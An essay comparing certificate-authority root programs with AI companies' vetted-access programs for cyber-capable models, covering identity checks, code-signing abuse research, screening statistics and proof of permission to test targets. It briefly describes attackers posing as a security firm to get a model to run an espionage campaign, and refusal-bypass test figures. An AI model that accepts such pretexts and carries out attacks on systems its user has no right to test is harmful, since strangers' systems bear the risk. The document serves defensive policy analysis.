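# Certificate authorities as a model for deciding which cyber defenders get advanced AI

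## Certificates, root programs and access to AI cyber models

A certificate authority (CA) is an organization that checks who controls a website and signs a digital certificate confirming it. Browsers use these certificates to tell a bank's real site from a copy. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root program, in which staff apply rules to decide which CAs their browser or operating system trusts. Nearly every secure connection on the web depends on one of these programs.

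In 2026 several AI companies took on a similar decision. Their strongest models can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. The companies therefore withhold part of this ability from the public and offer it to vetted security teams through trusted-access programs. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) was describing a new power center in the industry, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities. Root programs have done similar gatekeeping for far longer, but how much of their practice applies to AI access depends on details of both systems.

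### From a certificate to a trusted root

Suppose a customer opens her bank's site at bank.example. The bank's server sends her browser a certificate, a short file that contains a domain name, a public key, a start and end date and a CA's signature. The public key is half of a pair. Anyone may see it, while the bank keeps the matching private key to itself. The browser then makes four checks, roughly as follows:

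1. The domain name in the certificate must match the one the customer asked for, and today's date must fall within the certificate's dates.
2. The signature must be genuine. With the CA's public key, the browser can confirm that the CA signed exactly this content. Changing one letter of the name would break the signature.
3. The CA's key must lead back to something the browser already trusts. A CA keeps its most valuable key, the root key, out of daily use. The root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs the bank's certificate. The browser follows these signatures upward until it reaches a root certificate on the list that came with the browser or the operating system. If no chain ends on that list, the customer sees a warning.
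4. The server must show that it holds the private key, which it does by signing data from the new connection. An impostor who copies the bank's certificate gains nothing, because he cannot produce that signature.

All this establishes little about the bank. Ryan Hurst, a security practitioner who did consulting work for a CA in the 1990s, explains on his blog, Unmitigated Risk: "Public trust gives you authenticated identity, not authorization." A certificate for payments.example.com shows only that whoever controls that domain is at the other end of the connection, not that they are an approved vendor or a business partner. Some certificates also name a legal organization, but they don't show whether it is honest.

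### Two layers of trust

The four checks don't explain how the root certificate got onto the list. To explain that, Hurst distinguishes the graph of signatures the browser follows from a hierarchy of accountability, which explains why anyone accepts a CA's authority and when they stop accepting it. He thinks people confuse the two, and that nearly every interesting failure in the history of web certificates lies in the gap between them.

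A CA checks only whether each applicant controls the domain named in the certificate, such as bank.example. Software can usually do this in seconds, for instance by asking the applicant to publish a particular value at the domain. The CA does not assess the applicant's character, so a fraudster who registers a domain can get a valid certificate for it.

A root program has to judge a CA as an institution, by whether it guards its keys, follows its own rules and admits its mistakes. The CA publishes a statement of its practices, and an outside auditor samples its records to check that it follows them. Hurst notes that the auditors are usually accountants rather than security specialists, that they sample evidence supplied by the CA, and that the CA pays for the audit. The root program weighs this material together with the CA's past conduct. It can later distrust the CA, which means it stops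 accepting some or all of the CA's certificates.

That power also lets root programs set terms for the whole industry. Version 1.6 of Chrome's policy requires that any key hierarchy Chrome trusts be used only to identify websites. CAs had long issued certificates that could also identify the party opening a connection, such as one company's server logging in to another's. Chrome said it would distrust new dual-purpose certificates by June 15, 2026. According to Hurst, every major public CA published a schedule for phasing them out. Sectigo stopped issuing them by default in September 2025, and DigiCert followed in October.

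People call both a website with a valid certificate and a CA on the browser's list "trusted", but a CA can do far more damage. A website owner can misuse only their own domain, while a CA can sign a certificate for any domain, including those of people who have never dealt with it, and browsers everywhere will accept that certificate until somebody notices. Root programs vet a small number of CAs closely, which allows those CAs to check millions of websites quickly.

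### The AI programs

OpenAI started first, on February 5, 2026, with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" looks the same whether the person means to patch the flaws or exploit them. Filters strict enough to stop attackers had therefore hindered honest work too. The pilot based access partly on who was making the request. Vetted users would face fewer restrictions, and researchers who needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

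Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated April 7, gave access to launch partners including Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Apple, Google and Microsoft, which judge CAs, were also launch partners, so in this case another company decided whether they got access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the initial group at roughly 50 and added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access.

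Anthropic chose these partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test measures how much an organization has to protect, while a root program starts from how well a certificate authority behaves.

Both companies have since moved from invitation lists toward standing programs with tiers. In August OpenAI split its program, by then part of its Daybreak product line, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for general defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for vulnerability research, exploit development and authorized attacks on test targets. On October 6 Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes as follows.

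| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organizations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations only | Up to 25 |

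Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, the top tier, because it and the US government jointly review each organization in depth. Glasswing members move into this tier and need no new approval for current models.

Anthropic is also expanding what it permits. In October it was not yet reviewing applications from firms that wanted to build customer products on this access. By early December it was accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. The October rules listed reasons for turning an organization away. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capability or compel the organization to hand over access, and it is more cautious with organizations that mainly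 serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which Four Flynn, the company's vice president for security and privacy, announced on September 2. Flynn (2026) reported more than 650 partners in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology platforms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an applicant's security history and "record of ethical operations". Among the three companies' requirements, these checks are about the closest to a root program's review of past conduct. Partners may not share or resell their access. The program began with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap specialized model. By November it also offered vetted defenders Google's frontier model, Gemini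 4 Argon, without its cyber guardrails, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber prompted that report. The model went to a small group of Daybreak Red customers on November 5, with the remaining Red customers to follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI says researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers. Of the Linux vulnerabilities, 588 were new. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, the company rated the model Critical for cyber risk under its own safety framework. GPT-5.6-Cyber,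 the August model, was rated one level lower, at High.

The programs are hard to compare by size because they don't all count the same thing. Anthropic and Google count organizations, while the only figure for Daybreak is OpenAI's "thousands" of security professionals, reported secondhand in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. All three programs are probably small relative to eventual demand. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months, and its *Daybreak* invites local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, among others, to register for it.

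### What an access grant changes

An access grant is permission for one person or organization to use the withheld capabilities. Two separate mechanisms limit users' access to dangerous answers. Filters outside the model block some requests. The model is also trained to refuse certain requests, and it still refuses them when the filters are off.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) illustrates the two mechanisms with test results. OpenAI measured how often each model would carry out its own set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters, the same model completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers could get only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.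 Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

A Blue grant therefore makes almost no difference to requests of this kind, whereas a Red grant has a very large effect because it gives the customer a different model. OpenAI's sample prompts included a request for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Blue may matter much more for everyday defensive work, which the test did not cover. But some security researchers have complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA.

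The 95.0% figure comes from a test that OpenAI designed for its own use, and it measures willingness rather than skill. The two models were much closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a test of finding and writing up vulnerabilities, apparently because the cyber model sometimes wrote shorter reports. Sol also did better on a harder exploit-writing task at the standard length. So the gatekeeper is granting access to much that the general model can already do but refuses to do on request.

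At every access tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Who plays which part

The roles can be matched in two ways, which lead to different conclusions. In the first, an AI company resembles a certificate authority because of how it handles applications. An applicant sends in documents, staff check them, and the company issues a credential. The defender is then in the position of a website owner.

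In terms of what could go wrong, the AI company resembles a root program and the defender resembles a CA. A dishonest CA can endanger strangers' domains, and a dishonest defender with an unlocked model can similarly endanger strangers' systems, because the skills that find flaws in his own code work just as well on other people's. Anyone who wants AI companies to learn from root programs needs this version of the comparison, though it is inexact in several places.

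| Role on the web | What it does | Nearest counterpart in AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Root program | Judges whether a CA is fit to be trusted | The AI company's policy and review staff |
| CA | Checks applicants; could harm owners of any domain | For the power to harm strangers, the approved defender; for the checking of applicants, the AI company itself |
| Certificate holder | Presents a certificate to visitors | The individual user of a grant, who presents it to nobody but the AI company |
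| Relying party | Acts on the certificate | None |
| Auditor | Samples the CA's records | Partial: outside auditors and accreditation bodies whose reports some applicants submit |

On the web, certificate authorities (CAs) check websites, and separate root programs oversee the CAs. For AI cyber models, the AI company writes the access policy, checks applicants, grants access and runs the service that enforces those grants. Outside bodies supply some of the evidence, such as a testing accreditation, but they cannot grant access.

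An approved organization does a little of what a CA does, because it passes trust on to individuals whom the AI company may never examine. After Anthropic approves an organization, that organization's administrator decides which colleagues get access, up to the tier's limit. In the two higher tiers, the administrator can choose only from the team named in the application. Google likewise lets partners assign access among their internal security teams and requires them to track its use.

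The table shows no counterpart for the relying party, the person or software that acts on a certificate. Certificates are public so that strangers can verify them. A customer's browser checks the bank's certificate on every new connection and can refuse to continue. A grant of model access is a setting on an account that only the AI company's systems check. If a tester uses an unlocked model to probe a hospital's server, the hospital bears the risk, as the bank's customer does on the web, but it has nothing to inspect and no chance to refuse.

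### The argument from certificates

The case for treating root programs as a precedent has no canonical statement. Reconstructed, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Fitness can be checked.
2. Trust can be withdrawn before much harm is done.
3. Misconduct leaves public evidence.
4. The gatekeeper acts for those at risk.

Therefore, private gatekeepers can vet cyber defenders as they vet CAs.

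Each premise describes a condition that is already supposed to hold for root programs, and the argument needs it to hold for AI access too. A CA's fitness, for example, means competent, rule-abiding operation, as shown by published practices and audits. A defender's fitness consists of who they are (identity), what they are permitted to test (authority), and what they mean to do with the results (intent).

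The premise about withdrawal holds only if the damage done before withdrawal is small or can be undone. A browser maker can ship an update that makes its software reject a CA's certificates, and an AI company can switch off an account, but both steps take effect only from that point on.

Public evidence matters because a gatekeeper cannot watch everything itself. To use a false certificate, an attacker has to show it to someone's browser, which gives outsiders a chance to spot it. Public logs of issued certificates, known as Certificate Transparency, give them another. The corresponding claim about AI would be that a defender who abuses its access leaves traces that people outside the AI company can find.

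A browser maker that keeps a bad certificate authority on its trusted list puts its own users at risk, so it has a reason to remove that authority even if doing so would break thousands of working websites. Applying this argument to AI companies means assuming that they have a similar reason to protect the people whose systems their customers could attack.

The premises depend on one another. No entry check is perfect, but the argument can tolerate some bad admissions as long as misconduct comes to light and the gatekeeper is still able and willing to act in time. If one of these safeguards turns out weaker for AI access than for certificates, the others have to be stronger. For example, if intent proves hard to check at admission, misconduct has to be detected and access withdrawn correspondingly quickly.

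The conclusion that private companies can decide which cyber defenders get advanced AI leaves open whether another body would do it better. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent third-party organization, with members from government and industry, might eventually be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind.

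## Checking who someone is and judging what they intend

The argument's first premise is that a gatekeeper can check fitness. A defender's identity, authority and intent each call for different evidence.

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A passport and an entry in a company register can establish a tester's identity. To show that she is authorized to attack a hospital's network, she needs a separate agreement from the hospital for each job, naming the systems and the dates. No document records her intent, but a reviewer can look at her past work, ask what she wants the model for, and judge whether her answers make sense. She may still be lying, or she may change her mind after approval.

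An applicant can meet one requirement and fail another. A criminal can apply under his real name, and an honest tester can use the model on a system she has no permission to access.

### What a domain check establishes

CAs automated their most common check because it has a definite answer. It runs roughly like this:

1. The applicant asks for a certificate for bank.example. The CA replies with a token, a random string too long to guess.
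2. The applicant puts the token somewhere that only a person in control of the domain can write to. This can be a file at a set address on the website or a record in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.
3. The CA fetches the token from several network locations. An attacker who can misdirect internet traffic near one of the CA's machines might send its request to his own server, but he would find it much harder to fool machines in several parts of the world at once.
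4. If enough of those locations get the right token, the CA issues the certificate. Otherwise it refuses.

A thief who has taken over a bank's domain account will pass the CA's check as easily as the bank would, because the CA tests only control of the domain.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues free certificates automatically, defended this narrow scope in 2015, when people asked how it would keep certificates away from fraudulent sites. In *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015), who ran the organization behind Let's Encrypt, wrote that a domain-validated certificate ties a key to a domain and carries no information about the site's reputation, safety or real-world owner. Aas gave several reasons for not trying to do more. A CA can't see what a site does after it gets its certificate, and the content can change within minutes. Attackers refused by one CA can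 go to another, so screening is only as strict as the most lenient CA. Once nearly every site needs a certificate, wrongly refusing an honest site does it serious harm, and CAs become gatekeepers of online speech.

Let's Encrypt nevertheless agreed to check applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, because many people were uncomfortable with dropping such checks altogether. It stopped checking in January 2019.

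Fraudsters took advantage of this. In March 2017 Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store examined Let's Encrypt certificates for domains with "PayPal" in the name and estimated that about 14,766 of them, or 96.7%, had gone to phishing sites, according to Slashdot's *Over 14K 'Let's Encrypt' SSL Certificates Issued To PayPal Phishing Sites*, relaying a BleepingComputer report. He extrapolated from a sample of 1,000 domains, so the exact figure deserves little weight. In nearly all of these cases the CA had presumably done its check correctly, since the phishers did control their domains.

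Only some of Aas's reasons apply to AI companies. An AI company runs the model, so it can usually see what customers do after approval, whereas a CA cannot. But attackers can shop around among AI companies as they can among CAs, at least once several companies offer models of similar strength. One company's careful vetting then protects the public only to the extent that its competitors are careful too.

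### The other Stripe

CAs also sell extended validation (EV) certificates, which involve a closer look at the applicant. The CA confirms that a legally registered organization is behind the website and puts the organization's name in the certificate. Browsers used to display that name prominently, which encouraged people to treat it as a sign of safety.

In 2017 Ian Carroll, a security researcher, registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the well-known payment processor, which is incorporated in Delaware. Comodo, a large CA, sold him an EV certificate for his company. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll as saying that the whole process took him less than an hour and about $177. Willison's *12th December 2017* (2017) breaks this down into $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate. It adds that Apple's Safari browser hid the web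 address and showed "Stripe, Inc" in its place, so a fraudster wouldn't have needed a convincing domain name.

Comodo had made no mistake in its check. Helme points out in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that company names don't have to be unique worldwide, and Carroll controlled both the company and the domain. Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018 and explained why in *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (Sectigo). Carroll wrote on Mozilla's public policy mailing list, mozilla-dev-security-policy (2018), that this was at least four months after issue. By then another CA had issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company. When a list member objected, Ryan Sleevi replied that the new certificate fully complied with the EV guidelines.

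DigiCert, a rival CA, had a partial safeguard. It said it compared each EV request with a table of EV certificates it had already issued (DigiCert, 2018). If another customer already held one in the same organization's name, DigiCert contacted that customer before going ahead. DigiCert admitted that its process for settling such conflicts was not well defined, and the table could only flag names already in it.

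Comodo correctly verified that a company called Stripe, Inc existed and had asked for a certificate. The danger came from what users would conclude from the certificate. An AI company that confirms an applicant is a registered security firm has learned about as much as Comodo did. However, Carroll was an honest man making a point, and his experiment can't show how often criminals use the same method.

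### When publishers had to give their names

Software publishers provide better evidence on that question, because researchers have collected malicious programs that carry publishers' signatures. To sign a program, a publisher gets a code-signing certificate from a CA, which is supposed to verify the publisher's identity. Windows shows the verified name when the program requests extra privileges, and some antivirus products are less suspicious of signed files. Verified identity thus serves as a proxy for good conduct, on the theory that identifiable publishers will behave well to protect their reputations.

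In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras measured how criminals got around this. They began with about 70 million distinct files that had set off Symantec's antivirus software, roughly a million of which carried a publisher's signature. They removed adware and other unwanted programs, along with files they couldn't fully examine, which left 153,853. They then counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. That left 325 files, few enough to inspect by hand. Of these, 136 had malformed signatures, many of them probably copied from other programs. The other 189 had proper signatures, made with 111 different certificates.

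The researchers looked at what else each certificate had signed. If it had signed harmless programs as well as malware, they inferred that an honest publisher had lost control of it. If it had signed only malware, they inferred that criminals had got it directly from a CA, and they searched company directories to check whether the name on it belonged to a real business.

| How criminals got a valid signature | Certificates |
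|---|---|
| Stole the key of a legitimate publisher | 72 |
| Infected a legitimate publisher's machines, so that it signed malware unknowingly | 3 |
| Obtained a certificate in a real company's name | 22 |
| Obtained a certificate through a shell company | 5 |
| Unclassified | 9 |

The identity check failed for 27 certificates, including one that named a Korean delivery company with no apparent reason to sign software. For 75 others, the CA had probably identified the publisher correctly, and the problem arose later. One publisher told the researchers that all its developers had access to the machines holding the signing keys. Similarly, checking a defender's identity does not stop somebody else from stealing the defender's login.

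Kim and colleagues were studying criminals who hide, so they reasonably left out adware publishers, who typically sign under their own names with certificates they obtained legitimately. But these publishers are the clearest example of an accurate identity check that didn't ensure good conduct.

### Buying an identity

By 2017 criminals could buy certificates. For *Issued for Abuse* (2018), Kozák, Kwon and colleagues searched 28 forums and various underground marketplaces and found four leading vendors. When one vendor opened a web shop, the researchers recorded its stock every five minutes for 104 days. The shop sold 41 certificates for $16,150, often within a day of listing them.

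An ordinary certificate cost $350 or $500 there, depending on the CA. An EV certificate, for which CAs vet the publisher more strictly, cost $2,500, or $3,000 from another vendor. EV keys are stored on hardware tokens, so the vendors had to mail them. Stricter vetting made a false identity several times more expensive, which must have put off some buyers, but the trade continued.

The vendors claimed to get their certificates directly from CAs rather than stealing them. Kozák and colleagues tested this claim in two ways. They first compared the shop's stock with certificates found on malware. The shop's owner had said he used British companies. The researchers found five certificates from the CA Thawte that named British publishers and dated from the observation period. Thawte had issued all five on days when the shop put a Thawte certificate on sale. The companies were young, and some were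 only about a month old when they got their certificates.

The second test used timing. A thief might steal a key at any point in a certificate's life of one to three years, so abuse of stolen certificates should be spread fairly evenly over that period. Someone who buys a new certificate will probably use it at once. The researchers gathered 14,221 malware samples signed with 1,163 certificates, and for 603 of these they had a trusted record of when the signing happened. In the largest cluster of related malware, criminals had used about 60% of the certificates within a month of issue. This timing can't prove where any single certificate came from, but it fits the vendors' account much better than it fits theft.

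The vendors also sold certificates that already had a good reputation. SmartScreen, a filter built into Windows 10, warns users about programs from unfamiliar publishers even when the signature is valid. According to the shop, a publisher could avoid the warnings by first getting harmless programs installed on 2,000 to 3,000 machines. One vendor did this in advance and charged $800 for a certificate with a reputation, compared with $400 for one without.

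This practice undermines the rule Kim and colleagues used to identify stolen keys. They counted a key as stolen if its certificate had signed both harmless programs and malware, but such a certificate may have belonged to a criminal from the start. Most of the malware they studied dated from before Windows 10, so their count is probably not far off, though later researchers have needed another method.

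In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million signed malicious files, far more than the 2017 study. The collection includes 11,797 certificates from publicly trusted CAs that criminals had used to sign malware. The researchers could classify 536 of these certificates, relying mainly on the reasons CAs gave for revoking them. Criminals had stolen the keys of 238, obtained 184 in the name of a real person or company, and obtained 114 under an invented identity. So the identity check had failed for a little over half of the classified certificates, compared with about a quarter in the 2017 study. The shift may be smaller than it looks, because CAs had explained only some of their revocations and the other 11,261 certificates remain unclassified.

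In the same collection, about 88% of the 1.9 million malicious files signed with certificates from public CAs were adware and similar unwanted programs, which suggests that much of the bad software came from outside the criminal trade. These programs do less harm than malware, and the proportion depends partly on how the researchers gathered their files.

Industry rules require CAs to refuse anyone they know to have deliberately signed suspect code, but some rejected applicants also came back under different names. Zhao and colleagues describe an abuser who lost two certificates from the CA Sectigo and then got 16 more from it under fake identities. Others slightly changed a company's name, for example by replacing a capital I with a lowercase l or inserting an invisible character. These tricks work when the CA compares names by exact spelling, and CAs could prevent some of them by limiting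 the characters they accept.

The invented publishers were most often in Russia, Armenia and Vietnam, although Armenia ranked only 85th among the home countries of honest publishers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that CAs rely on public registers that are less trustworthy in some countries than in others. AI companies that accept defenders from many countries will probably have to use some of the same registers.

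### What AI companies ask for

The AI companies collect several kinds of evidence and ask for more before granting more powerful access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed setting access tiers by identity, use case, security posture and defensive impact. Users of the more permissive models would have to undergo identity checks, make legal attestations, commit to basic security measures, report abuse and accept monitoring.

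Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals verify their identity on a web page, while companies apply for their teams through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI calls part of this process "know your customer", a term from banking, where firms must establish who is behind an account. When the article appeared, the program was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

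OpenAI looks for a track record when it awards free model use to teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Google looks at an applicant's security history and ethical record before granting access. Anthropic reserves its higher tiers for organizations, so individuals can apply for them only through an employer or another organization.

| Evidence | What it helps establish | What can still go wrong |
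|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | A real person or company is behind the application | The identity is stolen, or its true owner has bad plans |
| Organizational ties | Somebody else answers for the user | The organization is a shell, or the user is a dishonest insider |
| Track record | The applicant has done legitimate work before | The record is borrowed or built for show; honest newcomers have none |
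| Account security | Outsiders will find it hard to take over the grant | The approved user misuses it |
| Legal attestations | The applicant has accepted the rules | A liar signs as readily as anyone |

Each kind of evidence has some use. A signed attestation can give the AI company grounds to act against a user who breaks it. It may also deter a consultant who has a business to lose, but it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Account security guards against the theft of an honest holder's credentials, which was behind most of the certificates in the 2017 study.

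None of this evidence reveals intent directly. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's April policy called for stronger verification, "clearer signals of intent" and better visibility into how people use the models. OpenAI also said it might limit the permissive models where it can see less of this use, such as when a customer's data is not retained or when access runs through another company's platform. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect to determine intent when a customer applies.

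A stated purpose is easy to invent. The operators of GTG-1002, the state-sponsored group described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), presented their work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The case shows that serious attackers know to pose as defenders, but these operators told their story to the model rather than to a human reviewer, so we can't conclude that they would have got through an application process.

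### Screening for a rare kind of applicant

Even a good check for something rare performs worse than people expect. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 50 are malicious. Reviewers catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
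| Refused | 45 | about 498 | about 543 |
| Admitted | 5 | about 9,452 | about 9,457 |

The check reduces the share of malicious people from one in 200 applicants to about one in 1,900 of those admitted. But five malicious users now have access, and only about 8% of the people refused were malicious. The reviewers can't tell which ones, so a refusal is weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

With 200,000 applicants and the same proportions, the program would admit 100 malicious users and turn away 9,950 honest defenders. A program of that size is plausible given Anthropic's June estimate of eventual demand.

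Stricter reviewers would admit fewer attackers but refuse more honest applicants. If they caught 98% of malicious applicants but refused 20% of honest ones, they would admit only one attacker from the original group and refuse 1,990 honest defenders. Those refusals would probably fall most heavily on people with little evidence to show a reviewer, such as students, small firms in countries with poor company registers, and volunteers who maintain open-source software, some of which millions of people use.

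The example also assumes that everyone applies once. If each malicious applicant could try five times under new names, with the same 10% chance each time, about 20 of the 50 would get in. Applying once to each of five AI companies would have a similar effect. In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because a clumsy forgery tends to fail everywhere. But the returning certificate buyers show that repeat applications are a real problem.

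A program can tolerate fewer malicious members when each one can do more damage, and an attacker with an unlocked model can do far more than a phisher with a certificate. Reviewers can check applicants more thoroughly in a small top tier than in a program open to thousands, which is a good reason to limit the most dangerous capabilities to that tier. But a determined attacker would also spend the most on a false identity to get those capabilities.

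### Don't root programs judge character too?

Someone who favors the comparison could object that domain checks and code signing are the wrong parts of the system to compare, because the party on the web that resembles an approved defender is the CA. Root programs judge whether a CA is honest and careful. They distrust CAs over their conduct, so they must think such judgments are possible.

Root programs can judge a CA's intentions because they have an unusually good record to work from. CAs publish their practices, undergo audits and answer for their mistakes in public, sometimes over many years. In *DigiCert*, an incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Bugzilla, DigiCert listed faulty certificates one by one, with links to public logs. The errors included "Delware" and "Virgina" in the field for the state where a company was registered. Mistakes like these do little harm, but a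 root program can learn a lot from how quickly a CA finds them, whether it admits to all of them and whether they happen again. Outsiders can check the list against the logs, so a CA that leaves something out risks getting caught.

Few defenders have a record comparable to a CA's. A well-known researcher may have published vulnerability reports for years, and an established testing firm may have accreditations and references. But much of a penetration tester's work is confidential, because clients rarely want their weaknesses made public. A reviewer sees only the examples the applicant chooses and can't tell what is missing. There are also far more defenders than CAs, so an AI company can't follow each one as closely as root programs follow CAs.

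An AI company could build its own record by starting new users at a low tier and raising them as they prove reliable. Honest newcomers could then earn trust without already having a reputation. Attackers would have to spend time and money on looking respectable, which the certificate vendors' customers were evidently willing to pay for. Zhao and colleagues traced one certificate, issued in 2016, that was used to sign more than 60 harmless programs before it was used on malware. Shortly before it expired, it was used to sign a program linked to APT27, a hacking group. The owner may have planned this from the start, or a thief may have stolen the key late.

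## Checking permission to test a target

An AI company that can't judge what applicants intend could instead have them prove, before the model attacks a system, that they own it or have the owner's permission to test it. This is easier to prove, and a user's intentions matter much less if he can attack only those systems. CAs already work this way when they give a certificate for bank.example to whoever controls that domain, without asking about their plans.

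### Three kinds of proof

The right proof of permission depends on the target. For a web host, a machine that serves a website, the AI company could reuse the token check that CAs run. Once the user published the token in the DNS record for shop.example, for example, the company would add that host to the list of hosts the model may contact. The company's software would block the model's traffic to every other host, and the company would repeat the check every few days.

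A DNS record shows who controls a domain name, but that person can point the name at any machine. An attacker could register a domain, publish the token and then set the domain's address to a hospital's server. This weakness matters little for certificates, because a certificate for the domain would give the attacker no power over the hospital. But a model with permission to attack the domain would attack the hospital's server.

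The AI company could instead require the token in a file on the server itself, where the attacker couldn't put it. The company would also have to restrict the model to the IP address it had checked, or the attacker could later point the domain name at a different server. Even then, someone who rents space from a hosting company may control a website without having the right to attack the machine it runs on, which other customers may share.

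A private repository is a store of source code that only invited people can see. The user could prove authority over one by installing a small program supplied by the AI company, if the hosting service lets only administrators install it. But an administrator doesn't necessarily own the code. Anyone can copy public code into a new private repository and become its administrator, and a thief can do the same with stolen code.

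A penetration tester working under contract doesn't control the client's systems, so the client would have to take part. The client could prove control of its domains with tokens, then sign a scope document listing the systems, the permitted methods and the dates. The AI company would confirm that the signature came from whoever passed the domain check, load the scope into the model's permissions and delete it when the job ended. This would stop testers from naming clients who had never agreed to the work. However, each job would have to wait for the check, and the AI company would learn which clients were having their systems tested. Some clients would also list systems that belong to their suppliers.

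### What the programs check now

OpenAI's controls mostly enforce limits that the customer sets. In its August guidance, OpenAI told customers to specify which systems and actions are authorized, and to enforce those limits with scoped permission profiles, which are settings that restrict what the model may do. A profile can keep an honest tester's model away from the wrong server, but a dishonest tester can add a victim's server to the profile unless somebody checks that he has permission to test it.

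Approval for the stronger models is likewise granted to the customer. According to OpenAI's technical documentation page *Daybreak Red*, defenders who do authorized research and testing need separate approval. That approval covers a kind of work rather than a particular target, so customers are apparently responsible for getting permission for each target.

According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI added further controls with GPT-6 Cyber, including checks on whether the model's behavior matches the user's authorization. Requests sent through OpenAI's API must also come from approved networks by default. The network rule makes stolen login details less useful, but it doesn't restrict which systems the model attacks. The behavior checks come closer to verifying permission to test a target. However, they depend on an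 accurate record of what the user may test, and a false record would make an illegal attack look authorized.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing deals with authority mainly through its choice of members. The first partners used Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own codebases, and by June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Many of the organizations Anthropic added that month were companies or nonprofits that maintain code many others rely on. Anthropic also planned to prioritize maintainers of critical open-source software in later expansions. Maintainers have an obvious right to examine their own code, and they can fix what they find. But partners also run a lot of software that others maintain, and maintaining their own code gives them no special authority over that software.

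### Four targets

The repair works much better for some targets than for others, depending on how far a flaw reaches beyond the system the user has permission to test.

| Target | Proof the user could give | Where else a flaw found there would work |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own application | Domain token and repository access | Usually nowhere, if the flaw is in code the company wrote |
| An open-source library | None needed, or consent from its maintainers | Programs that use the affected part of the library |
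| A device the researcher bought | Possession of the device | Other devices with the same software |
| A company's own server running Linux | Domain token and administrator access | Other machines running an affected version of Linux |

Proof of authority works very well for a target like an online banking application that a bank wrote itself. The bank can prove its right to test the application with a token and repository access, and an outsider can't pass these checks. A dishonest employee might, but a mistake in the login page's code probably exists nowhere else, so it would help him attack only the bank and its customers.

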